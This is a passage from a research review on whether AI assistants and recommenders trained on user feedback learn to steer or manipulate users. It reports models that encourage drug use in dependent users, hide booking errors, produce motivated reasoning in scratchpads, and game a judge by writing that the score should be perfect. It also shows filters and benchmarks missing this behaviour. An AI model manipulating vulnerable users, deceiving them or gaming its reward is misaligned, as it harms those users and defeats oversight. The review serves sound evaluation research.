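A tester recruiting people at random would need about 800 users per arm to find those 16, which is still a fiftieth of 40,000. With simulated users, the tester can instead write as many profiles with the relevant trait as the test requires.

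It is hard to know which trait to test, and the favourite-colour experiment shows that guessing may not work. But with a simulator, a tester can easily try many. Suppose a tester checked 100 traits and divided the 5% significance level by 100 to allow for the extra false alarms. Each trait would need about 38 runs per arm, or 3,800 per arm in total. Williams and colleagues point out that such a test must use inputs like those in training, so outsiders without access to the training data may miss the behaviour.

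Pairs of profiles like Mateo's that differ in only one trait could make the test more sensitive. The tester would compare the assistant's replies to the two users, or the users' later decisions. A larger difference after training than before it would suggest learned steering. A difference alone would not, since a good adviser might reasonably speak differently to a dependent person.

Asking the assistant would not have revealed this behaviour. When Williams and colleagues asked one of the trained models, it answered that recommending drug use is never excusable, and by default it advised against drugs. When they added two lines describing a dependent user, it recommended drugs.

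### Benchmarks and attempted remedies

Williams and colleagues gave their models three standard tests. The first measures how much a model's answers to quiz questions shift when the user suggests an answer. The second measures whether a model praises a piece of work more when the user says they like it or wrote it. The third measures how often a model completes a sentence with toxic text. Higher scores are worse on all three. The original model scored 0.14, 0.31 and 0.12, and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored slightly better on each, at 0.13, 0.30 and 0.10.

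Targeting only partly explains this, because the tests also missed behaviour that affected everyone. The booking-assistance model scored exactly the same as the original model, and the action-advice model improved on all three tests. Only the therapy-talk and political-questions models trained entirely on gameable users got noticeably worse, though not on the test about praising work.

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harmful behaviour by adding examples from two public safety datasets to the training data. This made little difference to the behaviour, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data, but it did improve the test scores. The therapy-talk model trained with safety data scored 0.06, 0.24 and 0.04. It looked much safer than the original by these measures, but it still encouraged harmful behaviour.

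The more recent *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning in settings that included therapy-talk and political flattery. It found that safety training lessened the harm in some environments and worsened it in others, depending on their design.

Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions, including one that rated harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and filtering failed in two ways.

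In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. In booking-assistance and action-advice, the judge missed subtler behaviour. It stopped the assistant from learning to lie about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge could see the hidden error messages, and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception.

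Filtering also makes the judge less useful as a detector. Training can only reinforce conversations the judge doesn't flag, so a low rate of flagged conversations afterwards may mean the assistant has learned behavior the judge misses. A tester would need a different judge or, better, a direct measure of what users went on to do.

### What the assistant's reasoning can show

Williams and colleagues had some of the models write out their reasoning in a private scratchpad before replying. They looked most closely at a therapy-talk model trained with 10% gameable users. Its reasoning, like its replies, depended on the user. When a dependent user was tempted to take drugs to stay awake at work, the plan in the scratchpad was to stress the benefits and leave out the risks. For an independent user with the same history, the plan was to discuss the dangers and suggest alternatives.

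The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user. In one scratchpad, the model concluded that the doctors were wrong, and in another it misread the notes to mean that the user would die without the drug. The reasoning rarely included a stated intent to exploit the user. Williams and colleagues call this pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning", because training on ratings had shifted the reasoning towards whatever earned reward.

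This is weak evidence about intent. Other research has found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer, so neither a kind justification nor a sinister one can establish whether the model was strategically manipulating users. The instructions also told the model to keep asking why it had its goals until it reached "the root" of its motivation, which may have prompted it to invent motives. In booking-assistance, the scratchpad changed the behaviour it was meant to explain. Models that had made up booking details stopped doing so, although they still didn't mention the error.

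None of this weakens the evidence that training caused the behaviour, because that evidence comes from comparing models and users, not from what the model wrote about itself.

### Would real users reward this?

The feedback may have been unrealistic. Williams and colleagues concede that real booking tools don't always fail and that harmful decisions don't always turn out well. Language-model users may also be too easy to please. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that they were more sycophantic than the assistants they talked to, while real users were less sycophantic than the assistants.

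Williams and colleagues reply that their argument doesn't depend on typical users behaving this way. They wanted to show that models can learn to steer users in plausible settings, and the 2% experiment suggests that a small minority of gameable users is enough. Some people probably do reward validation, rate a reply before its bad effects appear, or have no way of knowing that a booking failed.

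The reply is convincing on one point, that good feedback from most users doesn't protect the rest. But a minority's influence depends on its share of the feedback, which may differ from its share of users. In the simulation, every user rated every model response, and only the top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up. If gameable users gave the highest ratings, 2% of users could supply up to 32% of the positive examples. On a real platform, where most people never rate responses, gameable users' share could be larger or smaller, depending on how often they leave ratings.

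Training on real feedback has produced milder problems. Han and colleagues trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn hearts, and these versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The most heavily trained one sometimes ended conversations for no reason and said goodbye on every turn. But Han and colleagues also rewarded helpfulness, which may have prevented worse behaviour.

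Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. We can't tell from those cases whether the training was responsible, because there was no comparison group. Stronger evidence comes from a concurrent experiment on lower-stakes tasks, in which training on human ratings made models better at misleading the people who rated them.

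### Competing for a simulated audience

Later experiments have studied public persuasion rather than private conversations. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who gave their thoughts and chose between the messages.

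One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict what each audience member thought. El and Zou then had the trained models compete with the originals on new material, while GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. These are the main results for text feedback:

| Task and harm | Model | Contests won by trained model | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
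|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the election task and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts. They had told the models to stay truthful, but harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after training but still won more contests.

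The relative increases that El and Zou emphasise can make small changes look large. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6%, a clear increase of about three percentage points. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 39.6%, but if each rate comes from one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, that means about 13 misleading pitches instead of 9, a difference that chance could easily produce.

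The abstract also pairs figures that shouldn't be combined, because they come from different models or training methods. In the results, the 6.3% increase in sales comes from rejection fine-tuning, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from text feedback. The "increase in sales" is a win rate of 56.3% in contests between two pitches for the same product. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Its social media figures all come from the same model and method.

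In some cases, the results suggest that winning over the audience was not why the models learned to mislead. Rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's rate of misleading sales pitches from 0.91% to 1.43% but its win rate only to 50.1%. The false claims may have come with a more confident style that the audience neither rewarded nor punished. El and Zou report that harm and success tended to rise together, but each correlation is based on three points, one for the original model and two for its trained versions. A better test would be to remove the false claims from winning messages, leave the rest unchanged, and check whether the messages still win.

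El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. This suggests that the gain in persuasiveness carried over to people, but it doesn't show whether the misleading claims contributed to that gain or whether anyone would have bought the product.

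### Training over whole conversations

El and Zou's audience only chose between two finished messages, and most of the evidence from Williams and colleagues comes from conversations with one or two replies. Steering that lowers the current rating to raise later ones may need more turns to work. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to 10 steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two, which they attribute to unstable training. The reward may have favoured such steering even though the models didn't learn it, so the result gives little reassurance about longer conversations.

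Newer work does train over whole conversations. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a user simulator, then freezes it and trains an assistant through repeated conversations with it. The assistant holds a group of complete conversations for each task, and training reinforces replies from those that earn more reward than the group average. *MIMESIS* also turns the simulated user's private thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual replies. The assistant doesn't see these notes during the conversations, but they could still teach it a lot about what changes a user's mind.

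Researchers could use this kind of training to run the missing test of long-horizon steering. They could run action-advice with horizons of one and ten turns, using the same frozen simulator and a blind twin for each horizon. If the assistant pushed users towards harmful decisions more than its twin did, and the gap was larger at ten turns than at one, that would be good evidence that it had learned to influence users for the sake of later rewards.

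They would also have to check that the assistant had not just found a flaw in the simulator. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users tend to agree with an assistant's mistakes, so training can teach the assistant to win their approval without doing the task. It proposes also training the simulator to behave more like real users.

The exploit can be blatant. *OdysSim* (2026) trained a model to imitate human behaviour, partly through role-played social situations that a language-model judge scored on several scales, including the quality of the relationship. The model began writing in the dialogue that the relationship score should be perfect. The remedy was a detector that penalised such remarks during training, but this penalty could favour exploits the detector misses.

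## How can the missing comparison be measured on a platform already in use?

A platform's logs record what people did while its recommender was running, but not what they would have done without it. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. Counting every such click as the recommender's effect ignores that a shopper who wanted a hat might have searched for one anyway. By this method, recommenders account for roughly 10–30% of site activity and revenue, which is probably too high.

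Researchers outside the company usually see even less. Panel studies track what volunteers watch, but not what the site offered them. Audits use automated accounts that click on recommendations by a fixed rule. These accounts show what the site offers, but not what a person would have chosen instead. If such an account ends up watching partisan videos, the recommender is responsible only to the extent that a real person with the same history would have watched something less partisan.

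### Bots that share a real user's past

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two approaches. Their experiment worked as follows:

1. They took a sequence of 120 videos that a real person had watched.
2. Four bots, each logged in to its own account, watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four.
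3. The control bot went on to watch the person's other 60 videos.
4. The other three bots chose their next 60 videos by fixed rules. One always took the top video in the sidebar ("up next"), one picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.

The researchers then subtracted the partisanship of what a rule-following bot watched from that of what the control bot watched:

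$$\hat y_{\text{pref}}=y_{\text{control}}-y_{\text{alg}}$$

They attribute this difference to the user's own preferences. Reversing its sign gives the effect of leaving every choice to the recommender. For example, if a person's videos averaged 0.20 on a scale where higher scores are further right, and the "up next" bot's averaged 0.12, following the recommender would have lowered the average by 0.08.

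The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Hosseinmardi and colleagues drew 24,871 histories from the 4,583 people who had watched at least 140 videos. Only 1.12% of these histories were mostly far-right, and a random sample would have contained very few of them, so the researchers selected 93 histories that were far-right to varying degrees and 32 that were centrist. They ran the experiment two or three times for most of these 125 histories, for a total of 1,304 bot runs.

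Each video received its channel's score, which came from a statistical model of channels' political leanings. The scores averaged 0, with a standard deviation of 0.08. In their 2023 preprint, Hosseinmardi and colleagues count videos within one standard deviation of 0 as centrist and those more than two standard deviations above 0 as far-right.

Bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users had. The gap was small for centrist users and grew with the amount of far-right content in a user's history. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts the gap from the first 60 videos. For the "up next" bot, each far-right video added 0.003 to the predicted gap and each centrist video subtracted 0.001. Replacing 20 centrist videos with far-right ones would therefore widen the predicted gap by about 0.08, or one standard deviation.

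The regression's constant terms were 0.029 for "up next", 0.016 for the random sidebar and 0.047 for the random homepage. Each is the predicted gap for a history with no centrist, right-wing or far-right videos, which describes hardly any of the people in the study. About 30 centrist videos would cancel the constant for "up next". Hosseinmardi and colleagues take the positive constants as confirmation that recommendations moderate what people watch, but the direct comparison of the bots is better evidence. It showed a clear effect for heavy far-right viewers and little effect for centrists. A further experiment on far-left viewers gave similar results.

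People who had watched several far-right videos shortly before the bots diverged went on to watch more partisan content than the bots that followed recommendations from the same point. The researchers conclude that such a burst reflects a change in what the person wants, rather than setting off a run of more extreme recommendations.

They also tested how quickly YouTube adjusts when someone's viewing changes. A bot watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Within about 30 more videos, its sidebar looked like that of a centrist with no far-right history. The homepage became neutral on average at about the same time, but still showed a few far-right videos after 90. When the bot had first watched 120 videos from the far-right history, the homepage took longer to adjust, but the sidebar did not.

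### A bot has no mind to change

The bots had no preferences, so the experiment measured what YouTube offers to someone with a given history, but not whether watching those videos changes a person. A viewer who is becoming more extreme might also ignore moderate videos in the sidebar that a bot would watch.

The control bot also doesn't show what a user would do without a recommender, because it repeated choices that a real person had made on YouTube with recommendations on the screen, perhaps after years of following them. If the recommender had gradually given someone a taste for far-right videos, that person's history would be far-right and the bots following recommendations would look moderate by comparison. Subtracting one from the other would then count the whole gap as the effect of the person's preferences. The experiment therefore shows that YouTube was not pushing these users further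 at the time, but it provides little evidence about how they came to be far-right viewers.

The result also covers only YouTube in early 2023. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and said that this cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. Nobody outside the company can rerun the earlier version. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the histories left out viewing on phones. The experiment did not include a recommender with different training, so it could not have separated learned steering from incidental influence, even if the bots had drifted to the right.

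### The largest change a platform could cause

An alternative to asking what a platform has done to its users is to ask what it could do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change it can cause in its users by its own choices:

$$P=\sup_{a\in A}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\,\big[d\big(z_i,\;z_i(a)\big)\big]$$

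Here n is the number of users and A is the set of actions open to the firm, such as different ranking algorithms. For user i, z_i is the current value of the quantity being studied, such as minutes spent on radical videos, and z_i(a) is the value it would have if the firm took action a. The function d measures how far apart these two values are, and "sup" means we take the largest effect over all actions in A.

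This measure counts changes in both directions, whereas opposite changes cancel in the average difference Δ used to compare simulated runs. If a new ranking makes one viewer watch ten more minutes of radical videos and another ten fewer, Δ is zero but the average distance is ten minutes. The average distance caused by any single action is a lower bound on performative power, so an investigator can establish a minimum for the firm's power by testing one modest change.

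Hardt and colleagues also prove that a firm that wants accurate predictions has little to gain from steering when its performative power, P, is low. If the firm trains on existing data and ignores its own effect on users, its average error will be at most 4LP above the lowest it could reach by taking that effect into account, where L is the most that the error can change per unit of change in the data. With L = 1 and P = 0.01, steering could reduce the average error by no more than 0.04. High performative power makes steering possible, but does not show that any system has learned to steer or that steering is rewarded.

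### Rearranging other people's search results

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured a lower bound for online search without the search engines' help. The study was motivated by a competition case in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. The case depended partly on how much a result's position affects clicks.

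They wrote a browser extension, Powermeter, that rearranged Google and Bing results before the page became visible. Rearranging took about 40 milliseconds. For each new search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid adverts and shopping boxes. On Bing it only ever swapped the top two. If someone repeated a search, they got the same arrangement. Over five months, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks, and the researchers kept 45,625 of these after discarding each person's first four days and any pages the extension could not read reliably. Nearly 99% of the clicks were on Google.

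Google's first result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when it swapped places with the second, a loss of 19 percentage points or 44% of its clicks. When it swapped with the third result, it lost 27 points. If the outcome is whether someone clicks on Google's preferred result, Google's performative power over these searches is at least 0.27. Adverts and boxes added to the effect. On pages where Google would normally show a shopping box, the first result lost 66% of its clicks when it was moved down one place and the box and adverts were displayed above it.

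The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone, although the Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in Britain. A more important limit is that the experiment randomised searches instead of people. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues had to assume that a rearranged page does not affect how the same person behaves on later searches, and they kept the changes small to make this plausible. In the Commission's case, an experiment on Bing had to stop after a week because users noticed the worse results. The assumption is reasonable for their purpose, but it rules out the lasting changes that a test for preference steering would need to detect. Detecting those requires keeping each person in one arm of the experiment for weeks.

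### Switching a feed on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, did this on the social network X, again without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one that showed posts only from accounts they followed. The researchers paid users in the United States to stay on a randomly chosen feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed. The study therefore contained two experiments, one on turning the algorithm on and one on turning it off. This table gives the effects in standard deviations, with positive political effects being shifts in a conservative or pro-Kremlin direction:

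| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.140 | −0.055 |
| Policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| View that investigating Trump was unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| Attitudes to the war in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | −0.004 | 0.002 |

Turning the algorithm on changed people's views on current issues but not their party loyalties, while turning it off had no significant political effect. If turning it off had reversed the effect of turning it on, the combined measure would have fallen by about 0.12. The estimate of 0.017 is precise enough to rule out a fall of that size.

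The proposed explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed more posts by conservative activists, some users began to follow them, and those accounts stayed in their feeds when they went back to chronological order. In a smaller group whose feeds the researchers could inspect, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had been moved to the algorithmic feed than for those who had stayed on the chronological one. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in ways that make them easier to influence. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but acknowledge that they could not adjust for personality.

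If the explanation is right, switching a system off is a poor substitute for never having had it. In an earlier experiment, researchers replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one during the 2020 US election and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. The algorithmic feed may have had no influence, or it may have already influenced users in ways that did not wear off by the end of the experiment. The control bots on YouTube have the same weakness because they also start from a history that the platform helped create.

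The X experiment measured the total influence of all the differences between the two feeds, including which accounts they draw on, how they order posts, and any preferences the company has built in. It therefore cannot show how much of the effect came from training on users' reactions. The algorithmic feed favoured posts with far more likes (13,212 on average, against 2,781), which could have benefited conservative posts, but so could a deliberate choice by the company.

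Changing a single feature of a feed narrows down the cause. *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* (Beckwith, 2025) describes a browser extension that used AI to reorder people's feeds by how much hostile political content the posts contained. Within days, the reordering changed how participants felt about the opposing party. The researchers chose the ordering, so this is not learned steering either, but a ranking system could learn to change people in the same way if hostile posts increased engagement.

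### Holding back an update from some users

Companies can make cleaner comparisons than outsiders, because they can give a new model to some randomly chosen users while the rest keep the old one. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, report an early example from the chatbot company Chai. They trained a reward model on users' behaviour and used it to discard the chatbot's low-scoring replies. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and the number of users who came back rose by more than 30%.

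*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer series of tests at Meta, on chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each test sent about 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one for seven days. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth, which is based on how many days people used the chatbots, and 19.4% in depth, the average amount of use among people who used them at all.

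The exception shows why a held-back group is useful. On prompts from real users, a reward model preferred version 12's replies to its predecessor's in 70.7% of cases, the highest win rate of any version. But in the live test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

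The depth figures are hard to interpret because the model can affect who counts as a user. Suppose 50 people in the control group send an average of 10 messages each. If a new model leads 10 more people to try the chatbot, and they send 2 messages each, the average falls to 8.7 even though nobody sends fewer messages. Averaging over everyone in each randomised group, with zeros for those who never used the chatbot, would avoid this.

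These tests do not isolate the effect of outcome-based training because successive versions differed in their training data and reward models, and sometimes in the training algorithm. Also, the main reward came from trained annotators' preferences. Predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up were used only to select training examples.

However, the tests can become part of the training. Nie and colleagues switched reinforcement-learning algorithms after the new one produced more engagement in live tests. Their reinforcement learning scored one reply at a time, but a company that keeps whichever version wins a seven-day test also selects for effects that take days to appear. This is a weak form of the outer round of selection in Krueger and colleagues' unit tests.

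A week may also be too short to see people change, and a bad update may be withdrawn sooner than that. OpenAI began withdrawing its GPT-4o update three days after starting to release it, so keeping a group of users on the old model would have allowed only a few days of comparison with users who had the update.

The live test by Han and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of outcome-based training. They randomly assigned users to their three versions of Meta's chatbot, which differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Compared with the version that gave hearts no weight, the moderate one received 9.7% more hearts and the aggressive one 28% more. At a base rate of about 1,000 hearts per million replies, that is roughly 97 and 280 extra hearts per million. The 95% confidence intervals for these increases are 7 to 187 and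 187 to 374. They should be somewhat wider, because the calculation treats all prompts as independent even though one person may send many. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

This design can show that the change in reward caused the extra hearts. But the training was meant to increase hearts, and people may simply have liked the more cheerful replies. The reward also scored each reply by how likely it was to receive a heart, so the training did not reward a reply for changing someone in a way that led to hearts several messages later. The same three arms could test for steering if the company trained on whole conversations, kept each person on one version for several weeks, and asked everyone before and after about something that hearts do not measure, such as how much they rely on the chatbot when making decisions.

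## Does a difference between two simulated runs show what the system caused?

An experiment has *internal validity* if the system under test caused the difference between its arms. When a programmer writes the simulated user's rules, restoring a saved state puts exactly the same user in both arms. A language-model user starts from a short description, such as "a 30-year-old man looking for a laptop". Millions of people fit that description, and the model fills in the other details during the conversation, partly from what the assistant writes.

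### One description, two people

Lin and colleagues give the example of two health coaches, one who discusses exercise in technical terms and one who discusses it in general terms. The model playing the user may write like a serious athlete to the first coach and like someone who rarely exercises to the second. If the simulated user reports more satisfaction with the second coach, that coach may be better, or the model may be playing someone who is easier to please. This problem is called *user drift*, in which a language model starts playing a different kind of user, without any indication, depending on which system it talks to.

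Drift comes from the text that language models learn from. Athletes have more technical conversations about training than other people do, so a technical conversation is good evidence that the person in it is an athlete. But in an experiment, the researcher chooses the coach, so the coach's style is not evidence about the user.

Let L be the traits in the description, X all of the user's traits, Y the outcome and a the assistant. A randomised experiment on real people estimates

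$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid L]=\int \mathbb{E}[Y\mid a,X,L]\;P(X\mid L)\,dX$$

whereas a language-model user gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid a,L]=\int \mathbb{E}[Y\mid a,X,L]\;P(X\mid a,L)\,dX$$

Both formulas average the outcome over the kinds of people who fit the description. The first uses the same mix of people, P(X | L), whichever assistant they meet, while the second uses a mix that depends on the assistant. Under the second formula, the difference between the two arms therefore includes both the assistant's effect and the difference between two groups of people.

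Drift could account for the whole result in the invented warranty example, where 28% of simulated customers chose the warranty with the blind twin and 41% with the trained assistant. Suppose that neither assistant changes anyone's choice, and that 60% of cautious customers want the warranty, compared with 20% of others. If the simulator plays a cautious customer in 20% of conversations with the twin, 28% of customers choose the warranty. If the trained assistant talks more about repairs, and this leads the simulator to play a cautious customer in 52.5% of its conversations, 41% choose it. The 13-point difference looks like learned steering but comes entirely from the higher share of cautious customers.

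Lin and colleagues separate the two parts as follows:

$$\tau_{\text{true}}=\tau_{\text{observed}}-\tfrac12\big[(\mu_{1,1}-\mu_{1,0})+(\mu_{0,1}-\mu_{0,0})\big]$$

Here 1 is the trained assistant, 0 is the twin, and μ with subscripts a and a′ is the average outcome when assistant a talks to the mix of people that the simulator produces for assistant a′. Each pair of terms keeps the assistant fixed and changes the people. In the warranty example both pairs equal 13 points, so the true effect is zero. The correction can also be negative. If the trained assistant's breezy tone led the simulator to play more carefree customers, drift would hide real steering. Researchers can't calculate the correction directly because they never observe the two mixed cases, in which one assistant talks to the other's users.

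Sharing random draws between the arms makes the estimated difference more precise but does not reduce drift. Drift could also affect training. An assistant that learns from a simulated user's ratings might learn phrases that make the simulator play someone who rates generously, and these phrases would not work on a real customer.

### Raising a price and changing the shopper

Gui and Toubia (2023) described the problem earlier, using a simpler intervention, in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They asked GPT-4o-mini to play a shopper considering one of 40 supermarket products, at prices from zero to twice the normal price. At higher current prices, the model gave higher figures for what the shopper had paid last time, a competing product's price, and the days until the product expired.

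These associations are reasonable in ordinary sales data, where a high price may mean an expensive shop. But Gui and Toubia had set the prices themselves. As the price increased, the share of simulated shoppers who bought the product rose and then fell. Among about 1,000 Americans who answered similar questions, the share fell as the price increased.

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) replies that people also fill in missing details, and that a treatment can influence how they do so. Someone who sees an expensive cola may assume that the whole shop is expensive. On this view, the simulated experiment is sound, but its result may not apply in other settings. This is a good answer for beliefs about the surroundings, which a treatment can change in a real person, but not for facts about the user that predate the experiment, such as what she paid last week or whether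 she is an athlete. A test for steering needs those facts to be the same in both arms.

### Asking about things the assistant cannot change

Lin and colleagues propose detecting drift with *negative control outcomes*, traits that the treatment cannot change. After the conversation, the researcher asks the simulated user about such a trait, for example her age if the description left it out. The choice of assistant cannot change a real user's age, so if the simulated users' ages differ between the arms, the arms contain different people.

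To measure the difference, Lin and colleagues use the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares:

$$\mathrm{TVD}=\tfrac12\sum_z\big|P(z\mid a=1,L)-P(z\mid a=0,L)\big|$$

Suppose 50% of the simulated customers in one arm are under 35, 30% are 35 to 54, and 20% are older, while the shares in the other arm are 35%, 40% and 25%. The differences are 15, 10 and 5 points, so the distance is 0.15. This means 15% of the customers in one arm would have to change age group for the arms to match.

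Whether a distance of 0.15 is large depends on the number of conversations. The distance can't be negative, so chance differences always push it up. If both arms drew customers from the same 50/30/20 population, the average distance would be about 0.14 with 30 conversations per arm and about a third with 5. Averaging over many descriptions does not remove this effect, because chance raises all of the distances.

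A researcher can find out how much of the distance is due to chance by running the same persona with the same assistant twice and comparing the two runs. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, consider this comparison necessary for interpreting any difference between conditions. They also cite guidance against analysing repeated draws from one model as if they were independent people.

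### Where drift appeared

Lin and colleagues used six language models to simulate users: two versions of Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-4-31B, the much smaller Gemma-3-4B, and Gemini 3 Flash. Each user description initially gave only an age and a sex, taken from real people in existing datasets. They used 100 descriptions per experiment and ran each 30 times in both arms, except with Gemini, where they used 10 descriptions and 5 runs.

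In the survey experiment, the simulated user read a statement arguing either that border security should be a top concern or that it should matter less than immigration reform. The user then said whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high or low priority for the government. The negative controls were citizenship, race, political party, ideology, and the priority of five other issues, such as health care costs and gun violence.

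In the other experiments, the user asked an assistant to recommend a book or a film. The researchers had instructed the assistant to discuss a particular title favourably or unfavourably. After several turns, the user rated how likely they were to read or watch it. As controls, the researchers also asked the user about citizenship, race, party and ideology, and whether they had heard of the title before. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that no answer could influence another.

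Before any correction, the controls differed substantially between arms across models and datasets. Gemma-3-4B drifted most in the survey but, like GPT-OSS-20B, drifted very little in the film experiment. Lin and colleagues suggest that more capable models may drift more because they are better at inferring who would be having a given conversation. Gemma-3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B were also the worst at recalling the traits in their own descriptions after discussing a book. But Gemma-3-4B's drift in the survey doesn't fit this explanation well, and six models are too few to test it. In some settings, GPT-OSS-20B often refused to answer the control questions. If it refuses equally often in both arms, the arms look alike even if the simulated users differ.

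### Adding traits to the description

Lin and colleagues tested a remedy: describing the user more fully. After a round of conversations, they asked the simulated users in both arms about two further traits. For each description, they randomly picked one user's answers from the two arms combined, added those answers to the description in both arms, and reran the experiment.

The order of adding traits mattered. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status increased the distance between arms for several models, including Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3. Adding religion and how often the user attended services tended to reduce it. Adding questions related to the topic, such as how important party loyalty is to the user, reduced it further before it levelled off. In the recommendation experiments, the distance fell clearly for many models but hardly changed for others, mainly GPT-OSS-20B.

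The estimated effect of the intervention also changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted the original estimates. But a settled estimate can still be wrong, because traits that nobody asked about may continue to differ.

Writing the same traits into both descriptions may suppress some of the persuasion that the experiment is supposed to measure, as well as the drift. For example, one added trait is the user's answer to a survey question about whether US borders are secure, and a statement about border security could change a real person's answer.

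### Controls for a steering test

The negative controls have the same problem. Nobody expects a book recommendation to change a person's party, so a change in party suggests drift. But if researchers suspect an assistant of changing people's political views, those views are the outcome and can't also be the control, because a difference in ideology between the arms could be the steering they are looking for.

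Even in the survey, the five other policy priorities are questionable controls. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, seven weeks of an algorithmic feed changed people's policy priorities but not their party loyalties. One sentence about national security has far less influence than seven weeks of posts, but it could still prompt a real respondent to give terrorism, one of the five issues, a high priority.

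This objection doesn't apply to age and birthplace, but they may be too insensitive, because a simulator can turn a relaxed reader into a fussy one without changing her race or citizenship. In the book experiment, demographic controls sometimes barely differed between arms while the estimated effect kept changing as the researchers added traits.

A better control for a steering test would be a fact that predates the conversation and is closely related to the outcome. For political views, researchers could ask how the simulated user voted in the last election. For the warranty, they could ask whether she has ever paid for a laptop repair. In the invented example, suppose 70% of cautious customers and 30% of others have paid for one. The share would be 38% with the blind twin and 51% with the trained assistant, so drift would be easy to see. If the shares matched and the warranty choices still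 differed, steering would be a more plausible explanation, though the simulator might still vary some other trait that the question doesn't measure.

### Can a fuller description hold the user still?

Gui and Toubia found that a detailed description can distort the simulated user's decisions. When they told simulated shoppers the price of a competing product, the shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. Real shoppers are less attentive and also care about things other than price. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes the same bias, focalism, in which a model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. Gui and Toubia also expanded a description in twelve stages, from 14 personal traits to 30. The simulated purchases came closer to real people's choices at first, but the errors grew again as the list of traits got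 longer.

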